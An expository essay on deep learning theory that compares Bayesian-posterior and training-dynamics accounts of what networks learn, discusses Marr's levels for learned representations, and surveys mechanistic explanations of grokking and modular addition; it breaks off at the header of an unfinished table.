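| Result on the 100 test images | Networks trained with SGD | Gaussian process posterior |
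|---|---|---|
| Average error | 1.88% | 1.61% |
| Share of the sample made up of the 913 functions found by both methods | 97.70% | 99.96% |

The same few dozen functions accounted for 90% of each sample. One of them, which mislabels a single image, made up about half of each sample. For most of the most frequent functions, the two probabilities differed by less than a factor of ten, while an average function has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰.

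Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations in other settings, including a convolutional network trained on pictures of clothing, a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, and several variants of SGD. For some of these they used a rougher approximation to the posterior, and the match was less close. They concluded that the network's prior, rather than any special property of SGD, is the main reason large networks do well on new data.

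This is strong evidence for the as-if reading of the posterior, on which training usually returns the functions that the posterior makes probable. The posterior, which ignores the training process, predicted the results better than the neural tangent kernel, which idealizes training as gradient descent in an infinitely wide network with infinitely small steps. In ten million samples, the kernel produced functions that made up only 65.8% of what SGD had found, and it almost never produced two low-error functions that SGD found in around 5% of runs. Mingard and colleagues suspected that the infinitely small steps were the cause.

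The experiment is weaker evidence for the sampling reading, because counting functions doesn't reveal how training reached them. The comparison also covers only functions common enough to appear in a sample. Mingard and colleagues could calculate approximate posterior probabilities for functions with many errors, but could only conjecture that SGD behaves the same way for those functions.

The details of training had some effect. When the experimenters trained with Adam, a popular variant of SGD, and increased the batch size from 128, the average error rose from 2.20% to 2.67%. The larger batch also made the most common function less common. The posterior was the same for both batch sizes, so it can't explain the difference. Mingard and colleagues called such effects "second order", which seems fair for this experiment.

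### Where training and the posterior disagree

Mingard returned to the question in the 2025 thesis and gave a less general answer. The thesis attributes the close match to the width of the networks, since in very wide networks of this type the weights below the last layer stay close to their starting values. Training then resembles the last-layer case, for which the exact result holds. In these networks the probability that training finds a function, P_OPT, is related to its posterior probability, P_B, roughly by

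log P_OPT ≈ a log P_B + constant,

with a usually equal to 1 or slightly more. If a is 1.5, for example, a function that is ten times as probable as another under the posterior turns up about 32 times as often in training.

Many networks can't solve their task without changing the earlier layers. Mingard reports an experiment on a five-layer convolutional network that classified the MNIST digits. When training changed only the last layer, the network could fit all the training images only if that layer received at least 1,000 features. Just 20 were enough when training changed every layer, because the network learned features that its random weights did not supply. Even with 1,000 features, training every layer gave better results on new digits.

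Training no longer matched the posterior when Mingard compared a small convolutional network with its Gaussian process on CIFAR-10. Their average performance differed by only 1.4 percentage points, but they made different mistakes. The Gaussian process misclassified two photographs about 75% of the time, while the trained networks did so about 5% of the time. No value of a in the formula above would remove this difference. Here the Bayesian and dynamics accounts make different predictions about how the trained network will label a certain photograph.

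This result counts against the Gaussian process as a model of training, but it leaves some room for other Bayesian accounts. The Gaussian process is the posterior of an infinitely wide network, whose features are fixed. A Bayesian network of ordinary width can have features that depend on the data, and its posterior might have been closer to what training found. Testing this would require good samples from that posterior, and the difficulty of getting such samples also affected the work on cold posteriors.

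Mingard trained five-layer tanh networks on MNIST with Adam and found a different kind of failure when the initial weights had a very large spread. At the largest spread, the trained networks misclassified 9.8% of the test images on average, while a typical sample from the posterior misclassified 41%. The posterior mean, which combines all the samples, would have misclassified about 10%. So training behaved more like averaging over the posterior than like drawing a single sample from it. According to Mingard, this happens because gradient descent learns the strongest patterns in the data fastest, which reduces the influence of the random starting weights.

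The as-if and sampling readings are both wrong about these networks, since both predict error rates near 41%. The normative reading fits better, because an ideal learner averages over the posterior, and each trained network gave answers close to the ideal learner's. The posterior still doesn't explain why a single run should return something like the average. Explaining that requires the account of which patterns gradient descent learns first.

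The learning rate also affects how well the prior predicts the outcome. Mingard inferred, from the functions that SGD found, the prior that would have made them probable. At low learning rates, this effective prior should be close to the distribution of untrained networks. At higher rates, it put more probability on a few favored functions. Mingard leaves the reason open.

### Does singular learning theory apply to SGD?

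Singular learning theory is also a theory of the posterior, but it doesn't assume infinite width or fixed features. Researchers in this field call it a phase transition when the posterior jumps from one solution to another as data accumulate, as it did from the grass rule to the shape rule at about 9,100 photographs. Networks also seem to go through stages as they train, but these may not be the same process as phase transitions in the posterior.

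Filan asked Daniel Murfet, a University of Melbourne researcher and leading proponent of singular learning theory, about this in the 2024 podcast episode *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. Murfet said that Bayesians use "learning process" to mean the change in the posterior as more data arrive, while in deep learning it usually means a run of SGD. He said one might expect the two to go through similar stages, but that this is "not a theoretically justified step at this point in some rigorous sense".

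The distinction matters if the team has 10,000 photographs of dogs and cats from the start. The posterior for that dataset already favors shape, so there is no transition to observe. Training may still learn the grass rule first. If the weights then reach a local minimum of the loss, the gradient is zero, and full-batch gradient descent will keep the grass rule however improbable it is under the posterior. Gradient descent needs a downhill route to reach the weights that use shape, but the posterior probability of those weights doesn't depend on whether such a route exists.

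Murfet's best case for a connection comes from deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear functions between them. Such a network can only multiply its input by a matrix. Researchers have observed that, when the initial weights are small, training first finds a rough approximation to the right matrix using a single pattern, then improves it by adding one pattern at a time, which raises the matrix's rank by one at each stage. Each stage has a lower loss and a higher learning coefficient, λ, than the last. The posterior would pass through the same solutions in the same order as data accumulated. Murfet cautioned that theorists had only partial proofs of this even for linear networks, and that extending it to neural networks in general was "a big leap".

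Experiments on larger models also provide evidence, though it is less direct. Murfet and his colleagues tracked an estimate of λ while they trained language models with about three million weights. They found four or five stages in which the models' behavior changed, most of them barely visible in the loss. Preliminary results for GPT-2 Small, which has about 160 million weights, looked similar. They estimated λ by sampling approximately from the posterior near the current weights. This gave fairly accurate values for deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, whose true λ is known. The true value is unknown for language models, and Murfet trusted the changes in the estimate more than its size.

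These experiments show that λ is useful to measure during training, but not that SGD moves to a new region because the posterior favors it. We would expect λ to change under any theory in which networks build up their abilities in stages, since more complicated solutions tend to leave the weights less freedom. Murfet did not claim more than this. He expected the relation between the posterior and SGD to remain unsolved for some time, and thought it would be especially hard to determine for solutions that lie far apart in weight space. The rules about grass and shape may well be such solutions.

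### When the two accounts are rivals

The Bayesian and dynamics accounts are two levels of one explanation when training provably samples from the posterior, as it does in the two-weight model with equal learning rates and in very wide networks that train only their last layer. In wide networks on easy tasks, the posterior is a good approximation, and theorists can use it to predict which functions are common without following any training run. In the convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a Bayesian theorist who relies on the Gaussian process and a theorist who follows the training make incompatible predictions about particular photographs, even if their theories are assigned to different levels.

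A defender of the simple assignment might respond by building the training procedure into the prior. Cohen and colleagues showed that full-batch gradient descent at a learning rate η stays close to the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η. The defender could give every setting of the weights outside that region a prior probability of zero. The learning rate would then be one of the learner's assumptions, and the posterior would again describe what training computes.

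However, the sharpness is a property of the loss, which depends on the training data. If the team replaced its photographs, the forbidden region would move, and so would the "prior". The effective prior in the two-weight model also moved when the training input changed from (3, 4) to (4, 3). A rule that depends on both the data and the learning rate may accurately describe where training goes, but it is then an account of the training dynamics written in Bayesian notation.

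## Whether learned representations belong to the implementation level

Marr put a system's representations, such as the cash register's numerals, at the algorithmic level, one above implementation. His own theory of vision consists largely of intermediate representations, such as the "primal sketch", which makes edges and other changes in brightness explicit before later stages work out shapes. If the features inside a trained network are representations in this sense, they also belong at the algorithmic level, not at the implementation level, where the simple assignment puts features and circuits.

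Ku and colleagues treat artificial neurons as a language model's physical substrate, so they place features, which researchers find by recording and changing those neurons' activity, at the implementation level. But sorting findings by method separates some that belong together. When GPT-3 rated how similar pairs of musical notes are, its ratings fitted a helix on which notes an octave apart lie close together. Ku and colleagues place this finding at the algorithmic level, but they place the circular patterns that researchers have found in activations for cyclical quantities at the implementation level. Both findings concern how a network represents something that repeats, and their level shouldn't depend on whether the experimenter questioned the model or examined its activations.

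### Three things called implementation

A network's "implementation" can mean the chips that do its arithmetic, its particular weights, or its features and circuits.

Chips are the easiest part to assign to the implementation level. A phone and a data center can run the same classifier from the same file of weights and give nearly the same answers, just as a mechanical and an electronic cash register can add in the same way. The one complication is rounding, because a chip stores each number in a limited number of binary digits. A number format is a notation, so Marr would call it a representation, and a full account of the chip would have its own algorithmic level. For someone studying the classifier, though, rounding is part of how the machine multiplies, so it belongs at the implementation level.

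The weights are harder to place. If an engineer swaps two units in a layer, along with all their connections, the list of weights changes but the network does the same thing in the same way. With ReLU units, the engineer can also double a unit's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones without changing the network's output. These differences seem to be implementation details, but most changes to the weights alter what the network does or how it does it. Two classifiers with the same architecture can differ only in their weights, yet one relies on grass and the other on ears. Anyone can also copy the weights to another machine, so they resemble a program more than a device. They implement a circuit the way assembly code implements a Pascal program, and the chip implements the weights.

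Features and circuits have the weakest case for belonging to the implementation level. The argument for placing them there is that a circuit diagram specifies particular units and connections. But consider a claim that He and colleagues put at this level, that certain neurons encode whether a subject is singular or plural. If the units were swapped, the network would still represent the subject's number, but no longer in those neurons. Davies and Khakzar, who put features and circuits at the algorithmic level, point out that networks spread features over many units and that one unit can take part in several features. This is another reason to separate what a network represents from where it represents it.

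A small example supports their placement. The function XOR takes two inputs, each on or off, and returns 1 if exactly one is on. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, describe two ways to compute it. One checks whether at least one input is on and whether they are not both on, and returns 1 if both checks succeed. The other checks whether only the first input is on and whether only the second is, and returns 1 if either check succeeds.

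| Inputs | "At least one", "not both" | "Only the first", "only the second" | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The middle columns are the intermediate representations. The first method gives the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) the same representation, so it loses which input was on. The second method keeps that information but gives (0, 0) and (1, 1) the same representation. No relabelling or rescaling of units turns one representation into the other, because each has lost information that the other keeps.

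Marr defined a representation as something that makes certain information explicit, which suggests a test. If two networks differ in what information the next step can use, they differ at the algorithmic level. If swapping or rescaling units would remove the difference, it belongs at the implementation level. By this test, features and the operations on them are algorithmic, one level above where the simple assignment puts them. Trained networks do differ in this way. For example, researchers have found more than one circuit for modular addition.

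### A network with two weights

Even differences that look like implementation details can matter. For example, a network might multiply its input x by a weight a to get a hidden activation, then multiply that by a weight b to get its output, abx. Training it to output 2x on inputs with a mean square of 1 gives the loss L = ½(ab − 2)², which is zero for every pair of weights with ab = 2.

Under gradient flow, each weight moves against its own slope:

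da/dt = −(ab − 2)b and db/dt = −(ab − 2)a.

Multiplying the first equation by 2a and the second by 2b gives the rates of change of a² and b². These rates are equal, so a² − b² keeps its initial value throughout training. If the weights start at (0.1, 0.1), the difference is 0, and they end near (1.41, 1.41). If they start at (3, 0), the difference is 9. Combined with ab = 2, this gives b⁴ + 9b² − 4 = 0, so the weights end near (3.07, 0.65).

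Both networks double every input, so nobody could distinguish them by their outputs. Now add a small independent random error, with standard deviation s, to each weight. For an input of 1, the output changes by approximately a times the error in b plus b times the error in a, and its variance is

s²(a² + b²).

The sum a² + b² is 4 for the first network and about 9.85 for the second. If s is 0.1, the first network's output is typically off by 0.20 and the second's by 0.31. The sum is also the sharpness at the solution, so a large enough learning rate would rule out the second network but not the first.

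The second network is more robust than the first to errors in the hidden activation, because these are multiplied by b, which is 0.65 in the second network and 1.41 in the first. An error in the input doubles on its way to the output in both networks. The effect of rounding the weights depends on the chip's number format. A fixed-point format spaces its numbers evenly, so rounding errors are about equally large for all weights and tend to harm the second network more. In a floating-point format, the gaps between numbers grow with their size, and both networks lose about the same accuracy.

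The second network's hidden activation is about 2.17 times as large as the first's, like a length measured in centimeters instead of inches. Both activations make the same information available to the next step, and both networks multiply twice, so the difference is below the algorithmic level. The path of training determined this difference. A posterior over functions can't distinguish the two networks, and a posterior over weights that favors small weights doesn't explain why a run that began at (3, 0) ended at the less probable pair of weights.

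### How much a function leaves open

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out this freedom for linear networks with one hidden layer of any size. Such a network multiplies its input by a matrix W₁ to get the hidden activations and multiplies those by a matrix W₂ to get the output. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged. In the two-weight network, Q is a single number that multiplies a and divides b. Larger networks have further freedom, because the hidden layer can carry information that the task doesn't need as long as W₂ cancels it.

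Braun and colleagues described a network's representation by how similar its hidden activations are for each pair of inputs. Rotating the hidden activations does not change these similarities, so the description ignores one kind of arbitrary difference. They then considered a task in which a network has to report where each of several items belongs in a hierarchy. They chose weights that solve the task perfectly but produce hidden activations that, when plotted for all the items, form the shape of an elephant. The similarities in that network have nothing to do with the hierarchy. Conversely, two networks with identical hidden activations can compute different functions if their output weights differ.

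Braun and colleagues then found that requiring robustness to noise in the weights forces a representation to reflect the task. Robustness to noise in the inputs doesn't, and neither does good performance on new data, because the solutions that do best on a second dataset still include ones with arbitrary representations. When the weight noise is suitably scaled, the expected loss grows with the sum of the squared size of the hidden activations and the squared size of the output weights. In the two-weight network these are a² and b². All the solutions that minimize the sum have the same table of similarities, which the training data determine completely. In these solutions to the hierarchy task, items that are close together in the hierarchy have similar activations.

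They found similar behavior in a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units that classified handwritten digits. They changed the trained network's weights until its hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the label it gave any training image. In a separate test, they expanded trained networks without changing the function the networks computed, for instance by adding units with no outgoing connections. Noise in the weights harmed most of the expanded networks more than the originals. The evidence for nonlinear networks is experimental because nobody has a complete description of their solutions.

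These results show which representations are possible, not which ones training produces, because Braun and colleagues assumed no learning algorithm. Gradient descent isn't expected to produce a representation that looks like an elephant, for example. In the two-weight network, training from small, balanced weights leads to the solution most robust to weight noise, but training from unbalanced weights doesn't. It is therefore hard to infer the representation from the function alone, but a theorist who also knows the initial weights, or that the weights must tolerate noise, may be able to predict it.

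### The same picture from different circuits

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared two different networks that draw effectively identical pictures of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its color, so running it on every position draws the whole picture. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing parents from 15 candidates in each generation. An evolutionary algorithm then changed the weights and connections of the chosen networks. For the second, Kumar and colleagues rewrote the evolved network in standard layers, gave it new random weights, and trained it with stochastic gradient descent to reproduce the skull.

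Because the only inputs are pixel positions, each hidden unit's activity can also be displayed as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists through the later ones, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the hidden units' pictures are a disorderly patchwork, and the two sides of the skull match only at the output. Kumar and colleagues call the evolved network's representation "unified", because it stores each piece of information once, and "factored", because it keeps independent pieces apart. They call the trained network's representation "fractured" and "entangled", and compare it to code in which a programmer has pasted slightly different copies of the same routine in many places.

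They also varied single weights. In the evolved network, some weights had a recognizable effect, such as opening the mouth, and most changes left the skull roughly symmetric. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture with no apparent order.

The trained network may contain the same orderly features, but with each one spread over many units, so that looking at units one by one doesn't reveal them. By the XOR test, the two networks would then differ only in construction. Kumar and colleagues addressed this possibility by displaying combinations of units found with principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most, and by changing many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disorderly, and the evolved one still produced meaningful variations. These results make hidden orderly features less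 likely, though two methods can't rule out every way of recombining the units.

If the interpretation is right, the networks differ at the algorithmic level, because one reuses a procedure for both halves of the skull and the other doesn't. We can't predict from the function alone what each network will do when its weights change, as they do in further training.

The comparison is weaker evidence about gradient descent in general, because people on Picbreeder kept choosing networks whose offspring looked interesting, which favored networks that respond to changes in an orderly way. Kumar and colleagues also examined only a few pictures, and they do not claim that every network trained with gradient descent is fractured. For language models, they rely on hints from behavior. GPT-3, for instance, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials but got chickens, ducks and geese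 wrong every time. Separate procedures for adding different things would explain this, but so would one procedure that sometimes receives the wrong numbers. They note that such failures become rarer in larger models, but argue that a model could still be fractured inside. That is possible, so only examining the model's internals could settle the matter.

### What the order of learning leaves behind

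The difference in the skull networks came from two very different ways of finding weights, but Lampinen and colleagues found that even within one ordinary training run, features with the same role in the output can be represented very differently. They trained a small network to report two features of strings of 32 binary digits. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. After training, the network reported both features perfectly on new strings.

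They then measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer each feature predicted. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on what such results mean for neuroscience, reports that the easy feature accounted for over 50% and the hard one for around 5%. Yet the network needed both features equally, since each determined one of its two answers.

The order of learning explains part of the gap between the easy and hard features' shares of the network's activity. The network learned the easy feature almost at once, and that feature's share kept growing while the network was learning the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues taught a network the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. The rest of the gap seems to arise because a network can compute a complicated feature, such as XOR, in several ways, so its activity may track intermediate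 steps instead of the final answer. The gap disappeared when the researchers taught the hard feature first and also counted activity related to any pattern of that feature's inputs.

An account based on representations can easily go wrong, because how strongly a feature appears in the activations is better evidence about the history of training than about the algorithm. Suppose an experimenter finds that grassy texture accounts for most of the activity in a network that classifies dogs and cats, and ear shape for very little. The network might still use ear shape to decide many cases, and grass may be prominent only because the network learned it first. Activation patching could check whether the network uses ear shape, but a plot of the main directions of activity could not.

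The same bias affects comparisons between networks. Lampinen and colleagues compared networks by the similarities between their activations and found that a network trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked much like one trained only on the easy feature. Networks trained only on hard features sometimes looked more like networks trained on easy features than like others trained on the same hard features.

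### Do networks converge on the same representations?

Researchers have often found that independently trained networks develop similar representations, even though the points above suggest that representations could vary almost without limit between networks that do the same job. Simon and colleagues list common representations among the universal phenomena that a theory of training should explain. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks' representations converge as the networks become more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text.

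In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated the test with 1,024 images and matching texts. They showed the images to 17 vision networks and the texts to 12 language models, then compared the 204 vision-language pairs. Two of their similarity measures show the main result. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the similarities among all the items in one network with those in the other. Mutual nearest neighbors lists the 10 items closest to each item in each network and counts how many appear on both lists.

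Both scores rose with the capability of the language model, but Gröger and colleagues found that size alone can raise a score. Wide networks get a positive CKA score even when their activations are unrelated, and deep networks have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the texts so that they no longer matched the images, recalculated the best score many times, and counted only the amount by which the real score exceeded nearly all the shuffled ones. The correlation between CKA and capability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest neighbors stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are close together, but not on the distances between those neighbors or on the overall arrangement.

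*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected that this comparison changes two things at once. Nearest neighbors is a local measure that ignores distances, while CKA is a global measure that depends on numerical similarities. The paper added a global measure that ignores distances, which links all the items in each network into a single tree with the shortest possible total link length, then counts the links the two trees share. After the same correction, all 204 pairs shared more links than chance would explain, and more capable networks generally shared more.

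You and colleagues then gave less credit to a shared neighbor or link if its length differed between the two networks. Under a moderate penalty, a 10% difference in length keeps about 39% of the credit. This penalty reduced the local score to 39.2% of its original value and the global score to 34.9%. A penalty ten times as strict reduced them to 5.8% and 5.5%. The scores also rose less steeply with capability, which is more informative because, as You and colleagues acknowledge, a stricter penalty has to lower the scores. They concluded that networks converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, and much less on distances.

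The evidence for global convergence is weaker than one would expect from the measure's name. Unless distances are tied, a shortest tree links each item to its nearest neighbor, so at least half of its links are local. This may partly explain why the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs.

The convergence that remains is a reason to keep representations out of the implementation level. There is no reason to expect networks with different architectures, trained on different kinds of data, to share the details of their wiring, so whatever they share probably comes from the world that the images and texts describe. But shared neighbors don't show that two networks use the same algorithm. Braun and colleagues proved that even networks with identical hidden representations can compute different functions. The features that account for most of the activity also most influence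 which items are close together. If those are the easy features, as in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, two networks could share most neighbors and still compute the harder features differently.

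## Modular addition explained at three levels

Researchers have developed all three kinds of account for one small task, adding two numbers modulo a prime p. The answer is the remainder after dividing their sum by p. For example, 5 + 4 = 2 modulo 7, because 9 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 2. A network can do this as a classification task, taking two numbers from 0 to p − 1 and giving a score to each of the p possible answers. There are only p² pairs of inputs, so an experimenter can check every one.

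### Grokking

In 2022 Power and colleagues noticed that small networks trained on tasks like this sometimes answered new questions correctly only long after they had fitted their training examples, a phenomenon the researchers called grokking. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied grokking in a one-layer transformer, a small version of the kind of network behind most language models. In a transformer, a mechanism called attention combines information from different positions in the input, and ordinary layers of units then process the result.

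With p = 113 there are 12,769 pairs of numbers. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them, using the whole training set at every step. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 steps, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. This raises the questions of why the network found a general rule when memorizing would have fit the training data, and why it took so long.

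### Adding angles

Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns numbers into angles. It places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and k, the frequency, is a whole number. For p = 7 and k = 1, each number is 51.4° further round than the one before. The sum 5 + 4 then takes three steps:

1. Represent 5 by the cosine and sine of 257.1°, which are −0.223 and −0.975, and 4 by those of 205.7°, which are −0.901 and −0.434.
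2. Combine them with two identities from trigonometry. The cosine of the summed angle is cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223. Its sine is sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb) = 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975. These belong to 102.9°, the angle for 2.
3. Give each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right answer.

One frequency is enough in principle, but the right answer then beats its neighbors only narrowly. Adding the scores from several frequencies widens the gap:

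| Candidate answer to 5 + 4 | k = 1 | k = 1 and 2 | k = 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |

With 113 numbers on a single circle, the right answer would score only about 0.0015 higher than the next best. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

A weighted sum of five such cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues deleted any one of the five frequencies from the scores, the loss rose sharply. When they deleted everything except those five, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest had been making the network's predictions slightly worse.

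They also measured the five frequencies during training. For the first 1,400 steps, the network memorized its training pairs without using these frequencies. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, it gradually came to rely on them for the training pairs, while its loss on unseen pairs stayed high. The loss on unseen pairs fell suddenly only after this gradual change, as weight decay removed what remained of the memorized answers.

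### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this procedure the clock and found networks that use a different one, the pizza. The pizza starts with the same circle but takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on it. For 5 and 4, the midpoint is (−0.56, −0.70), at an angle of 231.4°, halfway between their angles. Doubling that angle gives 462.9°, or 102.9° after subtracting a full turn, which is again the angle for 2.

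The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values to double an angle, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. In this example, the approximation gives a direction of 100.2°, and the nearest number is still 2. ReLU units can easily compute absolute values. The clock algorithm has to multiply its two inputs, which attention makes possible.

The pizza algorithm is less reliable for some pairs of inputs than for others. The midpoint's distance from the center is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which is 0.90 for 5 and 4. The numbers 3 and 6 also sum to 2 modulo 7, but they are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, so their midpoint is only 0.22 from the center and a little noise could make the answer wrong. If a network uses the pizza algorithm, its score for the right answer should therefore depend on the difference between the inputs.

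Zhong and colleagues trained networks with p = 59 and found this dependence in a transformer whose attention they held constant, but not in a standard one. When they reduced the constant-attention network to a single circle, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula for about 75%. They then trained many transformers with different attention strengths and found a sharp switch from pizza to clock as the strength increased. Only about a third of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, so other procedures exist that nobody has yet described as fully.

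### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one abstract algorithm. They based the algorithm on the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies that a whole number from 0 to 90 is determined by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. For example, 3, 10, 17 and so on leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, while 10, 23, 36 and so on leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, and 10 is the only number below 91 on both lists.

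A prime modulus can't be split into factors like this, but combining frequencies narrows down the answer in a similar way. A unit tuned to one frequency responds to a group of numbers that lie close together on that frequency's circle. Each further frequency picks out a different group containing the answer, until one candidate stands out. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, for a modulus of 113, six randomly chosen frequencies have at least a 90% chance of giving the right answer a lead of more than 0.6.

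They found that first-layer units in clock networks, pizza networks and plain multilayer perceptrons all receive roughly the same kind of input, a wave in a plus a wave in b. In most settings, replacing the units with fitted waves left the network just as accurate. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also reports wave-like features in a diffusion model, a type of image generator, that does modular addition with pictures.

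By Marr's definitions, the abstract algorithm that McCracken and colleagues describe belongs at the algorithmic level, although they place it at the computational level in an appendix. The function is modular addition, and a network that had memorized all 12,769 answers would compute it without using any frequencies. A description that distinguishes that network from Nanda's is therefore about the procedure used to compute the function.

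The difference between the clock and the pizza belongs there too, like the difference between the two methods for XOR, because the clock and the pizza make different information available to the next step. After its second step, the clock has the same two numbers for 5 + 4 as for 3 + 6. The pizza's midpoints for these two sums point in the same direction but have different lengths, so the pizza keeps information about the inputs that the clock discards.

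Both descriptions can therefore be right, one coarser than the other. The clock and the pizza are two algorithms if the basic steps are multiplying and taking absolute values, but two ways to implement one step if that step is "narrow down the answer using one frequency". Experiments can't settle which steps to treat as basic, but they can show how closely a real network follows the ideal clock. McCracken and colleagues found simple waves in the first layer of clock networks, which suggests that these networks follow the ideal only approximately.

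### Why networks use waves

A network could fit every pair without using waves, so something in training must favor them. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, showed that the waves can be derived from one principle, maximizing the margin. The margin is the gap between the score of the right answer and the highest wrong score, on the pair where that gap is smallest. Larger weights would inflate the margin, so it must be compared between networks whose weights have the same overall size.

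For 5 + 4, the gap between scores is 0.38 with one frequency, 1.60 with two equally strong frequencies and 3.50 with three. That is 0.38, 0.80 and 1.17 per frequency, so using all the frequencies is best under the principle when the total strength is the same.

Morwani and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer of units that square their input. Squaring produces the products used in the clock, because (cos wa + cos wb)² contains 2cos(wa)cos(wb). They proved that if such a network has at least 4(p − 1) hidden units and the dataset contains every pair, every maximum-margin solution uses all the frequencies, and each unit responds to only one. By an earlier theorem, the lowest-loss solution approaches the maximum margin as the penalty on large weights shrinks towards zero. When they trained networks with p = 71 and a small penalty, the margin approached the predicted maximum and the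 weights had the predicted form.

This is close to a computational-level account of the learning process, since it derives the solution from what training is supposed to optimize. It also resembles a Bayesian account, in which a penalty on large weights acts as a prior. But it doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find the lowest loss, and it can't explain grokking, because the training set contains every pair and so there are no unseen pairs to test.

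It also predicts too many frequencies for Nanda's transformer, 56 instead of five. McCracken and colleagues found that a network uses only a handful of frequencies, instead of all of them, when it has a second hidden layer or learns its own representation of the input numbers, as Nanda's did, but they don't know why.

### From fixed features to learned ones

The dynamics account addresses the delay. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023; not the group that compared the skull networks) distinguishes two regimes of training. In the lazy regime, the network keeps its initial features, as very wide networks do. In the rich regime, the features themselves change. On this account, a network groks when it first fits the training examples lazily, with features that don't suit the task, and only later learns features that do.

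Kumar and colleagues mathematically analysed a simpler task, in which the target is half the square of an input's component along a hidden direction. The network's initial features represent linear functions much better than quadratic ones, so it first fits the examples with a spurious linear function, which makes its errors on new inputs worse. The weights turn towards the hidden direction later. If inputs have D dimensions, a network that keeps its initial features needs on the order of D² examples, while one that learns features needs only on the order of D. They expected grokking between these two amounts. With less data the network never finds the rule, and with much more there is no gap between its errors on old and new examples.

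The theory predicts that the delay grows with α, a number by which the experimenter multiplies the network's output. When α is large, tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the data, so the features hardly change. The theory also predicts a longer delay when the initial features suit the task badly. Experiments on the quadratic task confirmed both predictions.

Kumar and colleagues' results for modular addition are experimental. Changing α lengthened or shortened the delay in a small network with p = 23, and a low enough α removed it in Nanda's transformer. This is good evidence that lazy training causes the delay, because they changed the suspected cause and the delay changed with it. They did not derive how much data or time a network needs before it makes the transition.

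### Grokking as a phase transition

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) explains grokking with a posterior. It assumes that training uses Langevin dynamics and runs long enough to sample from the posterior, and that weight decay sets the prior.

They calculated what this posterior implies for a single hidden unit. With little data, the unit's weights only vary randomly around zero, so the unit has learned nothing about the target. At a certain amount of data, weights that detect a useful feature become just as likely. Some units then have the feature while others don't, much as droplets form in a vapor. With still more data, every unit has it. Physicists call such a transition first-order because the new state is distinct from the old one from the start.

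Rubin and colleagues applied this to two networks. The first learns a cubic function of a hidden direction, and its transition depends on the quantity

u = n²σₐ² / (σ⁴dN),

where n is the number of examples, d the number of input dimensions, N the number of hidden units, σ² the noise and σₐ² the prior strength of the output weights. In one version the transition comes at u ≈ 30.2. Doubling the data multiplies u by four, while doubling the number of hidden units halves it. The predicted distribution of weights matched trained networks well before and after the transition.

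The second network does modular addition with squaring units, like Morwani's. Rubin and colleagues reduced its posterior to an equation in one variable and calculated where the transition falls, replacing sums over training examples with averages over all inputs. They acknowledged that this replacement removes the gap between performance on training examples and unseen ones, although experiments on finite datasets showed both the gap and the new features. The calculation therefore predicts when useful features appear, but not the long period in which a network answers its training pairs correctly and fails on the rest.

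### Is weight decay necessary?

These accounts share a task, but they describe networks trained in very different ways:

| Source | Network | Training | Penalty on weights |
|---|---|---|---|
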